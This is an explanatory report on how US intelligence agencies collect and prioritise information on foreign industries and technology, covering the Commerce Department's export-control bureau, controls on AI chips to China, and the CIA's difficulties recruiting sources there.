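# US Intelligence on Foreign Economies and Technology: Why It Has Fallen Short and How It Could Improve

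## What economic and technological intelligence is, and who produces it in the United States

Techno-economic intelligence is intelligence on foreign industries, companies, supply chains and technologies, whether or not they have a military use. Officials who impose sanctions, license exports or subsidise domestic chip plants need it to judge how strong foreign producers are and how fast they are improving. In the United States the work falls mainly to the intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates.

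These bodies focused on the Soviet Union during the Cold War and on terrorism for much of the two decades after 2001. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in its 2020 review, *The China Deep Dive*, that they had not adapted enough to a rising China or to non-military problems such as economic security. Jay Clayton, then the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, made a similar case to senators in July 2026. He said that economic security is inseparable from national security and that the agencies must focus more closely on China's economy and on AI, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026).

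### The steps of intelligence work

*The Intelligence Posture America Needs in an Age of Great-Power Competition* (Shedd, 2020) quotes a common definition from Mark Lowenthal, an intelligence veteran. He defines intelligence as a process in which policymakers request information that matters to national security, and officers collect, analyse and deliver it. The purpose is to give decision-makers an advantage they would otherwise lack, ideally without the other side noticing.

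The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes the production of intelligence in six steps. The first is planning, in which the president, the National Security Council and the departments decide what they want to know, and coordinators turn this into requirements. Collection draws on recruited agents (human intelligence), intercepted communications (signals intelligence), satellite pictures, technical sensors, and public or purchasable material (open-source intelligence). Processing means decoding, translating and sorting the collected material. Analysts then assess it, work out what it implies for the United States and write up their conclusions. The fifth step is delivering the result to a customer, most famously in the President's Daily Brief, and the last is evaluating whether it was useful.

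People who have done this work don't think the process runs this neatly. An impatient official may demand a raw report before an analyst has reviewed it, and collectors go back for more information when an analyst notices a gap.

Some intelligence analysis draws on a single kind of collection, while all-source analysis combines everything available. The CIA's *Who we are and what we do* sorts the agency's finished work by purpose. The two categories that matter most here are scientific and technical intelligence, which covers foreign technologies, and warning, which alerts policymakers to urgent matters. Strategic warning is more demanding because it has to arrive early enough for policy to change, which for industrial policy can mean years in advance.

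### The agencies

Nine of the US intelligence community's 18 members belong to the Department of Defense, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Members of the IC*. The other nine are the CIA, the Director's office, and seven units inside civilian departments. The Congressional Research Service (2024) calls the arrangement federated, and each member has its own budget.

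The CIA recruits foreign agents, manages human intelligence for the whole government, and employs analysts who write all-source assessments for senior policymakers. In mid-2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, announced a reorganisation meant to speed up purchases of commercial technology, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). This changes the tools officers work with but does not by itself make anyone better at judging a foreign laboratory.

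The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and other signals, and protects US government systems. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), with more than 16,500 staff, studies foreign militaries, so it tends to study foreign industries as makers of weapons. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery, and the National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates the satellites. Imagery analysts can follow the construction of a factory or data centre month by month.

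The civilian offices are small, and their remits are narrower than their names suggest. Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis is part of a branch that pursues terrorist financiers, sanctions evaders and money launderers, work that differs from estimating how productive a rival's industry is. The Department of Energy's office, unlike the others, has access to scientists in the department's own laboratories, who can tell whether a technical claim makes sense.

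Unlike the others, the Commerce Department is not a member of the intelligence community. But its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced chips, so it needs to know what foreign firms can make and who really buys what. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Office of Intelligence* describes a liaison office that passes the department's intelligence needs to the agencies and briefs its leaders. The bureau also has its own analysts, in an enforcement unit that combines public and government-held information for licensing decisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration*.

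Under guidance from Dan Coats, a former Director of National Intelligence, a department outside the intelligence community must show an identifiable need and have secure premises before an agency shares classified material with it, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security is also thinly staffed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but the arm that reviews licences only went from 217 to 218, while controls on Russia and China multiplied. The bureau also kept information about licence applications in several classified and unclassified systems, and the other departments that review applications could not readily see all of it.

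The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the 18 members. Bill Pulte, then its acting head, announced a 30 per cent staff cut hours before the Senate voted on Clayton's nomination as director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Clayton took over in August 2026 and wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordination, according to Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*. In October he also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), and in November the acting leadership of its cyber office (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). He now oversees the agencies that produce intelligence on AI and is a leading user of it. This may help analysts' findings reach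 decision-makers faster, but it may also make it awkward for an analyst to report that the AI policy is failing.

### Three activities that people confuse

The same intercepted message can be used for different purposes, depending on who receives the information and why. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which engineers at a foreign chipmaker complain that half their output is faulty. If the agency sends it to officials who are drafting export controls, it is providing intelligence about a foreign economy for government use. If the message also shows that the engineers are working from designs stolen from an American company, and the FBI alerts the victim, the FBI is protecting a US firm against foreign spies. If an agency gives the chipmaker's production secrets to an American competitor to help it win business, it is committing economic espionage, which US rules have long barred.

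American officials usually use "economic espionage" to mean what foreign governments do to American firms. In this report, the term means a government's secret collection of information on foreign firms for the commercial benefit of its own country's firms.

Protection against theft is a large effort. The House Intelligence Committee noted that by February 2020 the FBI had China-related investigations open in all 56 of its field offices. But knowing what a rival has stolen is a poor guide to what it can build, so an agency can be good at catching thieves and still know little about the rival's industrial capabilities.

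Spying on a company is not in itself economic espionage either. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that information held by Chinese companies on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence for his agency. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary from Chinese state media, recounts the remarks. Ellis was describing targets of collection and did not specify who would receive the results.

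Intelligence usually goes to officials. *What is Intelligence*, an archived explainer, lists the customers named in the National Security Act of 1947: the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments and agencies, senior military commanders, and Congress. Companies are not on that list, so it attracted attention when the Washington Post reported in December 2026 that a new CIA unit briefs American AI laboratories on where Chinese AI work is advancing or struggling. China said it was "gravely concerned" (Stan, 2026, *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). Such a briefing could be a security warning or a commercial favour, depending on its content.

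### Why a chip factory is a different target from a missile base

Intelligence on foreign missiles was never easy to collect, but its meaning was fairly clear once collectors had it. Missile bases belong to governments, analysts can count the silos in satellite images, and test flights reveal a good deal about range and accuracy.

Chip plants and AI laboratories often belong to private companies, which publicize their work to attract customers, investors and recruits. They file accounts and patents, publish papers, and sell products that anyone can take apart. They may also exaggerate to impress investors, or withhold information for fear of sanctions. In China, "private" is a loose term because the Communist Party has committees inside many private firms. The House Intelligence Committee cites an estimate of 1.3 million such committees in 2016, seven times as many as ten years before.

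The most useful information is usually about know-how, such as whether a team can make a process work reliably, which photographs can't show. Much of the evidence is public, but only an engineer who has run a similar process, or a researcher who has trained a similar model, will recognise what an odd choice of settings in a paper reveals. *The Intelligence Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that open sources may prove as timely, relevant and accurate as any classified intelligence, an uncomfortable prospect for organisations whose standing depends on secrets.

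#### Making an advanced chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. The factory lays a thin film on the wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating and etches the pattern into the film. It repeats these steps for dozens of layers over several months, then cuts the wafer into chips.

Printing finer patterns requires light of shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced tools of the previous generation. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. A factory without them can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with slight shifts, but each extra exposure adds cost and increases the risk of misalignment. The name of a process node, such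 as "7 nanometres", identifies the generation of technology and no longer corresponds to any actual dimension on the chip.

Then there is yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model flaws land on the wafer at random, and the yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where *A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres and *D* the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. Take a small phone chip of 1 square centimetre. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 90 per cent of the chips work; with 0.5, 61 per cent do. A large AI chip of 8 square centimetres is far less forgiving, and the same two figures give 45 per cent and about 2 per cent. (Real makers do better than this on large chips, because they can switch off a damaged part and sell the rest.)

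A factory's value depends on its yield. If it processes 10,000 wafers a month and fits 60 large AI chips on each, it produces about 270,000 working chips a month in the cleaner case and 11,000 in the dirtier one. The factory looks the same from orbit in both cases. An engineer can learn about the manufacturing process by taking apart a working chip, but can't tell with certainty how many others were discarded. A working AI processor is also of limited use without fast memory and the specialised packaging that joins the two, so a count of processors alone can mislead.

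#### Training an AI model

A large language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, or token, and after each batch the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reward the model for good answers and for solving problems.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, is the usual yardstick of scale. For the first stage a rule of thumb is

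$$C \approx 6ND$$

with *N* the number of parameters and *D* here the number of tokens. The six comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model of 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips finish in about 17 days. In designs that use only part of the model for each token, only the active parameters count.

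Compute is only an input, and better methods can get more ability out of the same number of operations. A laboratory can also save effort by training its model on the outputs of another laboratory's model. Outsiders can test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the files don't show which chips the developer used or how many failed experiments came first. Foreign observers faced this problem with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models startled Washington in January 2025.

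### What outsiders can know

Intelligence successes tend to stay secret, because publishing one exposes the source, while events the agencies failed to foresee reach the newspapers. A record assembled from public cases will therefore make the agencies look worse than they are, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Former officials' accounts can bias the record the other way, because officials tend to recall that they saw something coming and the documents that would test the claim are classified.

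For its review, the House Intelligence Committee's staff read thousands of assessments and visited facilities of more than a dozen members of the intelligence community. The review produced 23 public findings, 36 public recommendations, and over 100 recommendations that remain classified.

So when a senior official says that a foreign breakthrough came as a shock, that is good evidence that the official was surprised, but it does not prove that no one wrote a warning. If a foreign chipmaker reached a new process node two years before Washington expected it, four different things could have gone wrong.

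- No agency obtained the facts that mattered, perhaps because nobody had asked for them. This is a failure of collection.
- The facts were in government hands, or in a trade journal on an analyst's desk, and analysts misread them, discounted them or never got to them. This is a failure of analysis. Intercepts that sat untranslated belong here as well.
- An analyst wrote a sound warning, and it arrived late or never reached the person who needed it. This is a failure of delivery. The committee asked at this step whether officials held the right clearances and even whether they had the equipment to open classified files.
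- The right person read the warning in time and set it aside. This is a failure of use, if it was a failure: an official may believe a warning and still judge that acting on it would cost too much.

The four failures look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires the file, with its dates and distribution list, and for recent cases the file is almost never public. The failures can also overlap. When a warning is so hedged that its reader reasonably ignores it, the fault lies partly with the analyst and partly with the reader. The distinction matters because each failure needs a different fix. Recruiting another agent inside the chipmaker would not help an export-control official who lacked clearance to read the first agent's reports.

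## How priorities are set, and why economic questions ranked low

US agencies rarely collect information on a foreign company unless a customer has asked for it and the request ranks high enough among everything else the government wants to know. Suppose an official in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau is deciding whether to tighten controls on the tools a Chinese chipmaker buys, and wants to know what yield the company gets from its newest process. Her question needs a place in the ranking, then a written request, and then someone with time to work on it, and it can fail at any of these steps.

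### From the president's list to a collection task

The process starts with a list of the topics that matter most to the president. In the White House's *The President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), President Biden told the deputy heads of the national security departments to update this list at least every two years. If they disagree, the department heads try to resolve the matter, and the president settles any remaining disagreements.

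The Director of National Intelligence turns the list into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what the agencies collect and where they spend. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes it as perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence. The framework dates from a directive that President George W. Bush signed in February 2003. Its core is a matrix that links issues to particular places or organisations, according to NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an internal newsletter that later leaked. One cell might pair China with missiles, and another China with emerging technology.

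The *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in January 2021, sets the rules for ranking the cells. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier. Agency heads and cabinet secretaries who need intelligence send in their views. A senior expert on each topic weighs the competing views and recommends a rank to the Director. Only the Director can change a rank. Under Biden's memorandum, the Director can also raise any item to Priority 1 in a crisis, for up to 180 days at a time.

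Collectors can't act on a cell in a grid, so someone has to write a requirement, which is a specific statement of what the customer needs to know. Each requirement carries the code of the priority it serves. For a chipmaker, "What share of the chips on a wafer worked last quarter, on which production line, and which imported etching tools can't the line run without?" is a better requirement than "How good is this company?"

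The requirement then competes with others for limited resources. A satellite can photograph only what lies beneath its orbit, a linguist can read only so many intercepts a day, and a case officer (the CIA employee who recruits and handles agents) may need years to recruit one engineer. A National Intelligence Collection Board advises on how to divide these resources, and the manager of each type of collection turns the national ranking into specific instructions. The Director settles conflicts, but the president can overrule the Director. The Secretary of Defense also controls some tasking under agreed plans.

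The Director's authority has often been weaker in practice. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme, quotes John Ratcliffe as saying that earlier Directors led the community "only on paper" and gave way to the CIA and other agencies. Ratcliffe, who signed the 2021 directive as Director and now runs the CIA, was crediting himself with starting to reverse this, so he was not a neutral source. Still, his remark suggests that agencies could follow their own preferences regardless of the priorities in the matrix.

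The matrix is classified, so outsiders can only infer from the rules where the chipmaker question is likely to be dropped. The cell for China and emerging technology may well rank high. But that cell holds hundreds of possible questions, and one about chips for missile guidance will interest the Pentagon as well as Commerce. The Commerce official may also be unable to write a good requirement, because she can't see what the agencies already know, so she can't tell them what is missing. Even if she writes one, she still needs a linguist who understands both Mandarin and semiconductor manufacturing, and naval analysts want that linguist too.

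The agencies' own evaluations may not reveal the gap either. The Director reports to the president every year on how well the agencies have responded to the priorities, and a central library of the agencies' reports is the official basis for tracking this. A topic with many reports can look well served even if none of them answers the customer's question.

Until 2021, another rule may have counted against questions about companies. The 2015 version of the directive required officials to weigh the damage to American commercial, economic and financial interests if signals collection came to light. This rule came from an order President Obama issued after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance. Ratcliffe dropped it from his version, although his former office told the Federation of American Scientists that Obama's order still applied.

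### Twenty years of counterterrorism

After the Cold War, the agencies lost money, staff and a clear purpose. The attacks of September 2001 restored all three for a single mission, counterterrorism. The House Intelligence Committee judged that the agencies then treated their traditional work as secondary, and that the 1990s neglect of longer-term threats went largely uncorrected.

The committee asked for a review of systems funded with counterterrorism money but used for other missions, which implies that some work on other targets had come to depend on the terrorism budget. It also recommended retraining programmes for counterterrorism officers, and found that the agencies had fully achieved the cooperation Congress ordered in 2004 only on terrorism.

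Counterterrorism and economic analysis also call for different habits. Counterterrorism analysts look for a person or a plot and quickly pass what they find to someone who can act on it, while an analyst of the chip industry has to follow the same firms for years and notice slow changes. Christopher Porter, who led analysis of foreign cyber threats at the National Intelligence Council from 2019 to 2022, argued in Compact magazine that a system built around single decisive moments misses damage that accumulates gradually. His example is Chinese hacking of American companies. Each theft was too small to be a national crisis, so the agencies left it to the police and the victims.

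If officials rank events by scoring them one at a time, they will miss large losses made up of many smaller ones, however carefully they apply the ranking. Hypothetically, if a loss had to reach $1 billion to get the president's attention, 300 thefts of $100 million each would never get it, even though together they would cost $30 billion.

Counterterrorism explains only part of the low rank of economic questions, though, because it pushed military work down too. Kari Bingen, a former senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the House Intelligence Committee in *2024 Priorities for the Intelligence Community* that technical study of foreign weapons had received less emphasis for 20 years, while China and Russia built hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. If counterterrorism drew attention away from both subjects, something else must explain why economic questions ranked below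 military ones.

### What the reviews found

The House committee's review is the best public evidence. It began in May 2019, and its staff spent hundreds of hours interviewing intelligence officers. They also asked customers in several departments how well the agencies served them, which internal reviews can easily skip. The committee concluded that, because of China, the agencies needed to provide more intelligence on subjects other than defence to departments such as State, Treasury and Commerce, which had not historically been primary customers. It wanted someone to write down in detail what these departments needed to know, and suggested that the agencies place staff with them, as they had done for counterterrorism.

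Another finding deals directly with how the agencies rank requests, but its verb is redacted. The published sentence starts with "existing intelligence requirement prioritization mechanisms" and resumes after the redaction with "particularly with respect to decision-makers outside of the Department of Defense." The missing words are presumably a criticism, since the committee later recommended changes to the ranking system. It is unclear whether the system ignored civilian departments or only served them slowly.

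The committee's starting point is also a reason for some caution, because it launched the review already believing that the agencies' ability to follow major rivals had "atrophied". It finished during the pandemic, so its complaint that the agencies neglected "soft" threats was mostly about disease and climate change. In that finding, the committee treated the economy as something such threats damage and did not mention the competitiveness of Chinese industry.

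Stromecki (2023), writing for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, reached a similar view in *Meeting the China Challenge*. She reviewed published work, talked to experts inside and outside government, and compared the agencies' abilities with the demands of competition with China. She concluded that the agencies remained organised around threats to American forces, borders, partners and the agencies themselves. One of her five areas for urgent attention was economic and technological conflict, and another was supply chains. She recommended more use of open sources, closer work with departments such as Commerce, and translation tools that can handle highly technical Chinese.

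The paper is short and does not include the number of interviews, an example of harm caused by a low ranking, or figures on how the agencies divide their resources. It also relies on an article by Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee during its review. It therefore offers less independent support than its date and publisher would suggest, although its description of the agencies' habits matches Bingen's and Porter's.

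The usual example of a late response is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, Senator Mark Warner said that policymakers had started paying attention only after Huawei had become the world's dominant supplier of network equipment. He blamed complacency about American innovation and "a little bit of inattention" to China's aims, according to an account published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. James Mulvenon, a China analyst, told the same hearing that the aims were hardly secret, since Beijing had published its plans in Chinese.

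Better spying would therefore not obviously have solved the problem. Warner spoke of "policymakers", a wider group than the intelligence agencies, and Congress had paid some attention to Huawei. In October 2012 the House committee published a long investigation of Huawei and its rival ZTE, which dealt with the security risk of putting Chinese equipment in American networks. No powerful customer was responsible for the separate question of whether Huawei would come to lead the industry.

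### A customer with little pull

A department with its own agencies, analysts and planners can press its questions at every stage of the process. Half of the intelligence agencies belong to the Pentagon, which also issued its own memorandum on intelligence priorities, *Integrated DoD Intelligence Priorities* (2015). The Commerce Department is an outsider and has only its liaison office.

Weakness of this kind tends to reinforce itself. If the export-control bureau sends few good requirements, few analysts learn what licensing officials do. The analysts' reports are then of little use, and the officials stop asking for them. The House committee seems to have had this in mind when it recommended better ways for economic departments to give the agencies feedback on their reports.

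Commerce is in a stronger position when it works through an established channel, such as the committee of several departments that screens foreign takeovers of American companies. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a directive on intelligence support for the committee's threat analysis, so officials don't have to argue for the priority of each new takeover case.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for a much larger export-control bureau. The enforcement figures below are those the bureau's head gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), and the totals come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres 2026).

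| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

For fiscal 2026 Kessler asked for $303 million, which he called the largest investment in the bureau's history, but Congress approved only $235 million. He also wanted to raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The 25 officials he reported a year later may include other kinds of staff, so the figures don't prove that the number of officers abroad doubled.

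Most of the new money would go to investigators. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers would help decide licence applications and testify in court, and they are the staff most likely to know what to ask an intelligence agency. Kessler did not mention clearances, secure rooms or access to intelligence in his prepared testimony. The bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term staffing plan and reassessed its needs with each year's budget.

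Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Recent settlements make that plausible. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments. But an office that justifies its budget by fines has a reason to pursue established companies rather than the shell companies in smuggling chains, which may have no money to pay.

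### What officials needed to know about AI chips

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, failed partly because officials didn't know that Nvidia, the leading American designer, could modify its existing chips to comply. The rule blocked sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which chips exchange data. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which draws on interviews with government and industry sources, officials thought Chinese buyers would have to fall back on a chip from 2017 and that Nvidia would need years to produce a new one that met the rule. But Nvidia could slow the data link on chips it had already designed by blowing tiny built-in fuses meant for dealing with manufacturing defects. It was soon selling a legal version of its best chip, the A800,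 in China, and a second, the H800, followed after minor re-engineering.

No agent inside a Chinese company could have supplied this fact, because the information was in California, but an experienced chip designer on the bureau's staff might have. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the administration didn't close the gap until October 2023. Most of the delay was therefore a failure to act on what the government already knew. Over roughly that year, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, although the total includes chips for other uses.

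Chinese firms had little reason to smuggle better chips until the October 2023 rule ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Kessler told Congress that his agents had helped indict three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

In a smaller scheme, a new company in the region might order $1 billion of servers. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy 25,000 chips, enough to finish the training run from the previous section in about a week.

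- In the weeks before the sale, officials need to know who owns the buyer and whether it could use the chips. So many would draw roughly 35 megawatts with their cooling, so a buyer with a rented warehouse and an ordinary electricity connection is probably going to send them elsewhere. Company registers, grid records and satellite pictures can all help here.
- Once the servers have left the factory, the useful facts are the freight company, the next port and any plan to repack the goods. An intercepted message about repacking may be worth a great deal on the day it is sent and very little a month later, when the servers are in a Chinese data centre.
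- After delivery, someone has to visit the site and look inside the racks, because empty casings look much the same from the aisle.
- A prosecutor needs evidence fit for open court. An agency may refuse to release an intercept for fear of exposing how it got it, and investigators then have to prove the same fact from shipping or bank records.

If officials identify the buyer as a front, the bureau can put it on the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before selling it controlled American goods. But the smugglers can register another company long before the paperwork is done. Stromecki suggested that the agencies adapt the skills they developed for tracing terrorist money to uncover hidden Chinese ownership. This is one of the few areas where economic intelligence can directly use what the agencies learned from counterterrorism.

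But more intelligence would not help much by itself. Kessler said his enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle. More tips from the NSA would add to the backlog unless cleared staff who understand the trade could sort the serious ones from the rest.

Officials also need to know how many chips get through to judge whether the controls work, but public estimates are uncertain. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had access to at least 10,000 H100s, which have never been legal to sell in China. DeepSeek reported using only H800s to train its V3 model, but as CSIS points out, it would have every reason to conceal an illegal purchase.

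### Whether military threats should come first

Defenders of the old ranking have a serious case, because people may die if analysts misjudge a missile force, whereas if they misjudge a Chinese chipmaker, the United States may lose some of its lead and have to rewrite a rule. Demand for military intelligence is also growing. Bingen testified that China had about 360 surveillance satellites in orbit by January 2024, more than three times as many as in 2018, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency was still replacing a master database built on 1980s technology.

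Her testimony supports the same ranking in another way. She said that much insight into technological competition lies outside highly classified reporting, in flows of capital, supply chains, academic research and the experience of companies that compete with Chinese firms. Secret collection is scarce and expensive, so it makes sense to save it for facts that nobody can buy or read. A submarine's noise level is such a fact, and a company's published accounts are not. (Bingen herself did not conclude that economic questions should wait. She wanted analysts to understand this side of the competition better.)

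The argument is strongest for satellites, because an extra pass over a factory reveals little about yield. It is weaker for analysts, because the hundredth analyst of a well-studied missile probably adds less than the first competent analyst of chip-making tools, even if the missile matters more. Some commercial facts, including real yields and the membership of smuggling networks, are also closely guarded, and secret collection may be the only way to get them. Advanced chips are hard to classify as commercial or military, since the same processor can train a chatbot or a targeting system.

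### New priorities in 2025 and 2026

The CIA's leaders now rank technology among their top priorities. Ratcliffe called it "another top priority" soon after he took over in early 2025, and said it was in many ways intertwined with the threat from China, according to Fox News' *China poses a 'geopolitical risk', GOP senator argues*. His deputy, Michael Ellis, said in May 2025 that the leadership's first priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep a decisive lead in fields such as AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries, as Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) reported. In September 2026 he added that the agency needed different intelligence targets, according to MeriTalk.

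Ratcliffe's language on AI has also grown stronger. In mid-2026 he called the most advanced models "digital nuclear weapons", according to *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026), the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas' version of an AFP report. At an Amazon Web Services conference he said that since becoming director he had ranked emerging technologies "right up there with China as our top priority" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). On 5 December 2026 he said that the CIA had been monitoring China's attempts to acquire advanced American chips, according to The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026).

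These statements are good evidence of what the leadership wants, but "technology" can also mean the tools CIA officers use. For instance, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Ratcliffe's plans for the agency's own use of AI. The CIA's director also does not decide the national ranking, and the current rank of foreign chipmakers and AI developers is secret.

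Even a real change in priorities takes years to produce results. A case officer who began looking for a source inside a Chinese chip plant in early 2025 may only now be getting useful reports, if the search succeeded at all. The CIA would also need analysts who can tell whether those reports make technical sense, and training them takes at least as long.

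## How information on foreign companies and laboratories is collected

Only some of the staff at a Chinese chip plant can see its yield figures. A US agency that wants the figures can recruit one of those people, intercept a message that contains them, or estimate them from what the company buys, builds and publishes. All of these methods leave gaps, and most have become harder to use in China since 2010.

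### Agents and intercepts

A process engineer who attends a plant's weekly production meeting would be an excellent agent. She could tell her case officer what the yield is, why it is low and which imported machine causes the trouble, and she could find answers to his follow-up questions. But she would probably know little about the company's other plants or its long-term plans. And if the CIA pays her for information, she has a reason to exaggerate what she knows.

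Some agents invent entire reports, and *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI makes this easier. Thomas Mulligan, who wrote it, is a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America. He points out that a fraud can give a language model real names, organisation charts and his own earlier reports, and get back a plausible new story. Image generators can add fake photographs and documents, which used to require, in most cases, help from a hostile spy service. An engineer with a genuine job title but no access to yield data could make up a believable figure, and a case officer without technical training would have trouble catching him.

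Mulligan also worries about leads that case officers never notice. Headquarters can send an officer a question about an obscure technology, but an officer who hasn't received the question may hear the answer at a dinner and not report it. Mulligan wants every case officer to have basic training in AI and a regularly updated list of what customers need to know about, including chip supply chains, the performance of new models and the evasion of export controls. Specialists at headquarters could handle the details. He makes few claims about how the CIA works today, so the article is better evidence of what a former officer thinks is missing than of current practice.

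Signals intelligence covers files copied from a company's network as well as calls and messages. A stolen spreadsheet might give the yield of every production line, which is more than most agents could provide. But the figures may be false if a plant manager inflated them for head office to protect his job. The most sensitive data may also be stored on air-gapped computers, which have no outside connection, so someone with access has to carry it out.

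AI could make intercepts less trustworthy too. Mulligan describes a scenario in which a hostile state hides its real phone calls among ten times as many convincing fakes, so that only one intercepted call in eleven would be genuine. An agent who knew which calls had taken place could make the collection usable again, even without knowing what anyone said.

### The loss of agents in China

In 2010 the CIA had its best information in years on the inner workings of the Chinese government, but then its agents began to disappear. Two former senior officials told the New York Times that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of them by the end of 2012. The newspaper's 2017 investigation also ran in The Irish Times as *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*. Former officials quoted in Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents*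 (2018) put the number executed at around 30, including people close to the agents.

Investigators disagreed bitterly about the cause. Some suspected a traitor, and in 2018 prosecutors indicted Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. Others blamed careless work in Beijing, where officers took the same routes to the same meeting places and met agents at a restaurant whose waiters worked for Chinese intelligence. Foreign Policy's sources put most of the blame on the online system that agents used to contact the CIA, because the Chinese arrested the right people so quickly. Iran had found the flaw in the system first and probably told Beijing, according to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom had helped build the network and had reputations to protect.

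According to published accounts, the agents worked in the government, the Communist Party, the military and the intelligence services. None is described as an engineer at a chip company. Losing them therefore probably hurt US knowledge of Beijing's intentions, such as which industries it would subsidise, more than US knowledge of what factories could make.

Rebuilding has been slow. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in July 2023 that the agency had made progress (The Washington Times, 2023), but five months later officials told the Wall Street Journal that it was still struggling (Political Wire, *American spies confront a new formidable China*, 2023). The CIA now also advertises for informants. A video it released in 2026 shows a disillusioned Chinese military officer, and its 2025 videos were about party officials (L'Orient Today, *CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military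 officers as informants*). Those are traditional targets, and a laboratory researcher might not identify with them.

### Surveillance and deep cover

A case officer used to be able to lose the people following her and then meet an agent safely. Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer, told Stars and Stripes (2025) that officers now have to be "perfect forever". Cameras may record the officer and the agent on their way to a meeting, and a security service can search the recordings months later with software that recognises faces and patterns of movement.

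Mulligan illustrates the limits of such surveillance with an officer who glues a memory card into a paper cup and tosses the cup on the ground for an agent to collect. Thousands of people drop cups every day, too many for a security service to investigate, but it can investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. He concludes that hiding an officer's identity will matter more, and that the CIA will need more officers under nonofficial cover, who pose as private citizens instead of diplomats.

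In October 2026 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was planning a programme of this kind, aimed at China and other competitors. Its officers would pose as businesspeople, according to IANS's *Pentagon plans deep-cover spy programme to wage economic warfare on China* (2026). The Post's sources, about six people familiar with the plan, said that it was not yet operational and that its legal basis was unclear. A Pentagon spokesman called the information "simply not true".

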